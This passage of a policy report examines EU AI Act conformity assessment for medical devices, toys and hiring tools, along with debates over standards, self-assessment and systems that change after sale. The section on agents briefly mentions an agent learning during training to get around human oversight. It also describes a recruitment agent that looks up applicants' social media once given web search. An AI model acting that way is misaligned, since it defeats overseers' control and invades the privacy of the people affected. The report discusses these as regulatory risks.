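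### Medical devices

The two medical device laws, one for devices in general and one for laboratory tests, are still in Section A. Under the general law, most of the simplest devices (class I) don't need a notified body, but those in classes IIa, IIb and III normally do. Class IIa diagnostic software that uses AI is therefore high-risk under the AI Act.

The complaint about overlap is easiest to understand for medical devices. Under one procedure in the general device law, a notified body assesses both the maker's quality management system and its technical documentation, and the AI Act's Annex VII requires the same two assessments. Bracy reports that DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, called the May deal a "missed opportunity" for device makers. The association said that small and medium-sized companies and start-ups make up 95% of the European industry.

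In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving both medical device laws to Section B, as part of a separate revision of the rules on medical devices. AI in medical devices would then be treated like AI in cars: still classified as high-risk, but subject to the AI Act's requirements only through later rules under device law. Parliament and the Council would both have to adopt the proposal. They did not make this change in the 2026 amending regulation, so device makers still have to prepare for the AI Act's requirements, which will apply to them directly from August 2028.

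### A toy with an AI safety component

Suppose a company makes a walking robot dog with a camera. AI analyses the images and stops the motors when a child's fingers come too close to the leg joints. The AI is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. Software in the same dog that recommended songs would not be a safety component.

The second condition is harder to apply. As with the wooden train, a maker who fully applies suitable harmonised standards needs no notified body. On a strict reading of Article 6(1), the AI in the dog would then not be high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues reject this reading. Article 43(3) contains a special rule for high-risk products whose makers can avoid a notified body by following standards, and on the strict reading no such products would exist. The European Commission takes the same view in its draft guidelines, relying on a recital of the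 new Toy Safety Regulation under which the maker's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. The AI in the robot dog is therefore high-risk whether or not its maker uses a notified body.

That does not mean that the dog must go to a notified body. Recital 20 of the amending regulation makes this explicit, and the amended Article 43(3) sets the condition. The maker may still use module A if it has applied two sets of harmonised standards:

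- toy standards that cover all the relevant toy safety requirements, such as those on small parts and flammability
- AI Act standards that cover all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, for which common specifications can stand in

If either set of standards is incomplete, or the maker follows only part of it, the dog needs modules B and C. So a maker who has followed every toy standard must still pay for an outside examination if, for example, no standard covers human oversight yet. To make the standards route easier, the European Union now requires the Commission to request standards that help makers meet the AI Act and the product laws together.

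The AI Act does not make clear who assesses the quality management system when a maker uses module A. Article 43(3) requires the assessment but refers to parts of Annex VII that describe the work of a notified body, and a maker using module A has no notified body. Presumably the maker assesses its own system, as the seller of the CV tool does. By 1 August 2027, a year before the rules apply to toys, the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two laws.

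## Does a product-safety model suit AI?

The procedures for the CV tool, the face-search system and the robot dog all assume that a company can check its AI against written requirements before sale, as a toymaker checks a toy train. Some legal scholars have doubted this from the start. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that standards bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would write the most important rules, and most providers would then assess themselves against those rules. Other critics point out that AI systems keep changing after the assessment.

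### Harm to fundamental rights

Testing an AI system for discrimination is harder than testing whether a wheel comes off a toy under a given pull. Two laboratories that run the same wheel test should get the same result, but whether a hiring tool treats older applicants unfairly depends on the job, the reason for any difference and what the employer does with the tool's ranking. A court may have to settle the question years later by weighing one party's rights against another's interests. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit examine the tension between product safety and fundamental rights in *The EU AI Act: Between the Rock of Product Safety and the Hard Place of Fundamental Rights* (2025). In a letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) accepted that putting fundamental rights into a product-safety law "might appear as a new challenge" for standards.

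Even requirements that sound technical involve value judgments. Article 15 of the AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) applies this requirement to the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. If 20 people in 10,000 have melanoma, an app that always answers "no" is also right 99.8% of the time, even though it misses all 20 cases.

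The provider of such an app has to make four choices. It must choose how to measure performance, since plain accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If it uses several measures, it must decide how to trade them off, because an app that catches more cancers will usually send more healthy people to a doctor. It must choose whom to test the app on, since good average results can hide poor results for people with dark skin. And it must decide how many missed cancers are acceptable.

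A harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness, now in preparation, should tell providers how to select and validate their measures and what to document, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to leave the four choices to the provider. Standards bodies usually avoid hard value questions, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates for so many different uses. The Act does make the provider justify its measures and report accuracy for relevant groups of people, so an authority can see what the provider chose, but the authority has no figure to compare the result with. This is a defect even by the framework's own criteria, under which an essential requirement should be precise enough to judge a product without a standard.

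In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) accept much of this but still defend standards, arguing that without them every provider would have to invent its own proof of compliance and assessors could hardly compare cases. They propose that general standards set the methods and kinds of evidence, while standards for each sector set the thresholds, such as the minimum share of sick patients that a diagnostic tool must detect. Product law has always needed such judgments, for example about how loud a toy may be. But someone still has to make them for hiring, credit and policing, where people disagree about fairness as well as safety.

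For now, the Act mostly regulates how providers work. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 directly addressed a risk specific to AI, such as biased data or people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Another 40 prescribed a process and 20 prescribed documents. The figure of 27 is approximate, because the raters were all AI specialists from the same institution and they agreed least about which requirements were specific to AI. The process requirements still matter, because Article 9 makes providers look for risks that the Act does not name, but good records do not ensure that a tool treats people fairly.

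The objection is convincing for thresholds but less so for measurement. A provider with suitable data can test whether its tool wrongly rejects more women than men, but the test cannot show how large a difference the law allows.

### Late standards

CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies working on the AI Act, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. The Commission made its first formal request for standards in 2023. The committee finished its first standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026, in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

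The table lists the main standards, using the working documents that Nannini and colleagues reviewed and later draft editions.

| Standard | Subject | Articles of the Act | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | Working draft, early 2026 |
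| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging; early drafts also covered transparency and human oversight | 12–14 | Published draft, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Published draft, July 2026 |

The July drafts are Slovenian editions, which appear in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026).

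A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gets a presumption of conformity only for its quality management system. The seller of the CV tool can still assess itself, but it has to find its own evidence that the tool is accurate and its data representative. The provider of the face-search system, however, needs a notified body because it has no full set of standards or common specifications to follow.

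The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international AI management standard that companies already use, as a shortcut, but found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its purpose differ from the Act's. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the European drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC later agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful public consultation, and aimed to finish by the end of 2026.

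The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules and gave the delayed preparation of standards as a reason in the amending regulation's recitals. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules should start only once standards and other support were available, as ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explained. The proposal also set latest dates. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and made those dates fixed. The rules for Annex III systems, such as the CV tool, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Fixed dates are better for the public because a slow committee can no longer hold up the law, but if standards are delayed further, providers would have to comply without them.

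Common specifications, which the European Commission can adopt when standards are missing, are supposed to prevent this. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning any. It preferred to support the committee and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Guidance is quicker to produce, but unlike common specifications it gives no presumption of conformity and would not let the face-search provider use the internal control route.

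The Commission's October 2026 proposal to write standards faster would help future laws more than the AI Act. Even its four-year target, counted from the 2023 request, would have run into 2027, well after the high-risk rules were first due to apply.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI committee. It wanted the Commission to publish each expert's employer, the consultants' clients, and the minutes of the meetings. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in free access to them. The group argued that people should therefore be able to see who writes them.

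The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the judgments therefore do not cover drafts or minutes. It also said that it held no documents on the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

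The Commission gave two answers about industry's influence that are in tension. It said companies should have a central role because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also said industry is in the minority. In a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission has no official statistics, a head count doesn't show who has the time to write the drafts, and the independents may include some of the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know about.

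There are some counterweights. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group on risk management and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but these sums have to cover their work on standards of every kind. Seven Commission officials follow the AI committee as non-voting observers.

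The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could push the standards bodies to be more open. The decision answers the charge that nobody supervises the process, but it does not give outsiders the information they need to judge industry's influence.

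### Self-assessment and few checks

The CV tool can go on sale without anyone outside the company checking it. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a trial that gives some idea of what a developer can learn from assessing its own system. The researchers rebuilt the software behind an art installation, a film whose plot changes with the viewer's facial expression, and assessed it with a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. At first they could not judge its fairness, because the data contained too little information about people's race and age. After they obtained better data, technical tests revealed further faults that a document review could have missed. Once they had corrected these, the system passed on reliability and fairness, the only two of the catalogue's six areas they examined.

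The researchers concluded that self-assessment is useful during development but cannot replace the missing standards. They also wanted to find faults, and a company with a launch date has less reason to look for them.

Defenders of self-assessment point out that the provider is legally responsible for its declaration, and that an authority can later check it by demanding the provider's documentation and training data, and in some cases its source code. If the provider breaches its duties, Article 99 of the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

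How much this deters depends on the chance of being caught. For ordinary products that chance is small, because authorities check few of them. AI may be even harder to police. An inspector can buy a toy in a shop and send it to a laboratory, but the CV tool runs inside an employer's systems, and a rejected applicant sees only their own result, which isn't enough to reveal a pattern. Authorities can at least use the EU database to find out which tools exist.

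Claims for damages will not fill the gap either. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. The rejected applicant would have to bring a claim under discrimination law, normally against the employer.

Outside assessment before sale, which critics often want for more AI systems, can also fail. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was auditing its quality system. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all of them announced, and never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. French authorities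 discovered the fraud in 2010. The Court held that the law then in force did not generally require a notified body to make surprise visits or test devices unless it had evidence that a device might not comply.

PIP deceived its assessor, which shows the risk of relying mainly on a firm's paperwork, although no procedure stops every fraud. Lawmakers responded in 2017 by making unannounced audits compulsory for medical devices. Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention unannounced audits, but its rule on testing by the notified body is stricter than the one that applied to PIP.

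Notified bodies also work under contract for the companies they assess, which legal scholars commonly criticise, according to Jacobs and colleagues. The model also requires enough notified bodies. Existing ones can assess AI in the products they already handle, but a private provider of biometric systems needs one designated under the AI Act. If the provider cannot find one by December 2027 and the standards are still incomplete, it cannot lawfully put a new system on the market.

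More outside assessment would probably catch some careless providers. It would help less with discrimination that appears only once employers use a tool on real applicants. Authorities need staff and technical skill to find such discrimination by checking systems in use, and the framework's record on ordinary products gives little reason for confidence that they will have them.

### Systems that change after sale

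A toy train is finished when it leaves the factory, but Bisconti and Galisai argue that a single evaluation at launch is not enough for AI. They point out that providers often update their models, and that the data a system processes in use drift away from the data used to test it. A CV-screening tool tested on last year's applicants may do worse when a new kind of job appears, even if nobody has changed the software. Yet a full evaluation after every update could be too expensive.

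The Act deals with part of this problem. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and Article 72 makes the provider collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. Deployers must also monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. These duties go well beyond the Decision's model articles, which mainly require a manufacturer to investigate complaints and, where appropriate, test samples.

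This may be enough for a tool that its provider retrains twice a year. The provider can define the planned changes, measure performance after each one and stop if the results get worse. It is harder to decide in advance how much deterioration should trigger a new assessment, and Bisconti and Galisai want standards to set that threshold.

AI agents are harder to fit into this model. An agent plans a task and carries it out step by step through other software, with little human involvement. In recruitment, it might read CVs, rank applicants, arrange interviews and send rejections. Suppose the employer connects it to a web search tool and it starts looking up applicants' social media. The underlying model is the same, but the system has new data and new ways to invade privacy. If this counts as a substantial modification, the employer takes over the provider's duties, perhaps without realising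 it. If it doesn't, the old assessment remains valid even though the system now behaves quite differently.

Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing everything an agent can do, all the systems and data it can reach, and everyone it affects. They also want other software to enforce the limits on the agent's access, so that these do not depend on the model's behaviour. Human oversight is also a problem, because an agent may learn during training to get around it. The draft standard on risk management would require providers to consider a system's autonomy. But by early 2026 the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the Act, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The Future Society, a think tank, expected the standards to be inadequate for the risks from agents.

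This is the objection the Act answers least well. Its requirements do keep a high-risk agent off the market if it drifts in ways its provider cannot trace, as a safety law arguably should. But most providers assess themselves, so this protection depends on the provider noticing the drift and admitting it.

### The planned revision of the framework

Other products now change after sale too. A software update can give a machine a new function, and a repair firm can rebuild a used one. In its 2022 evaluation of the framework, the Commission found that the common rules had generally worked well but fitted poorly with products that change in these ways.

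DG GROW has been preparing a revision of the framework called the European Product Act. A clearer general rule on when a changed product needs a new assessment would help makers of AI-controlled machines and toys, who have to apply product law alongside the AI requirements. It would not automatically help the seller of the CV tool. The 2008 Decision is only a template, so rewriting its model articles would not change the AI Act unless Parliament and the Council amended the Act too.
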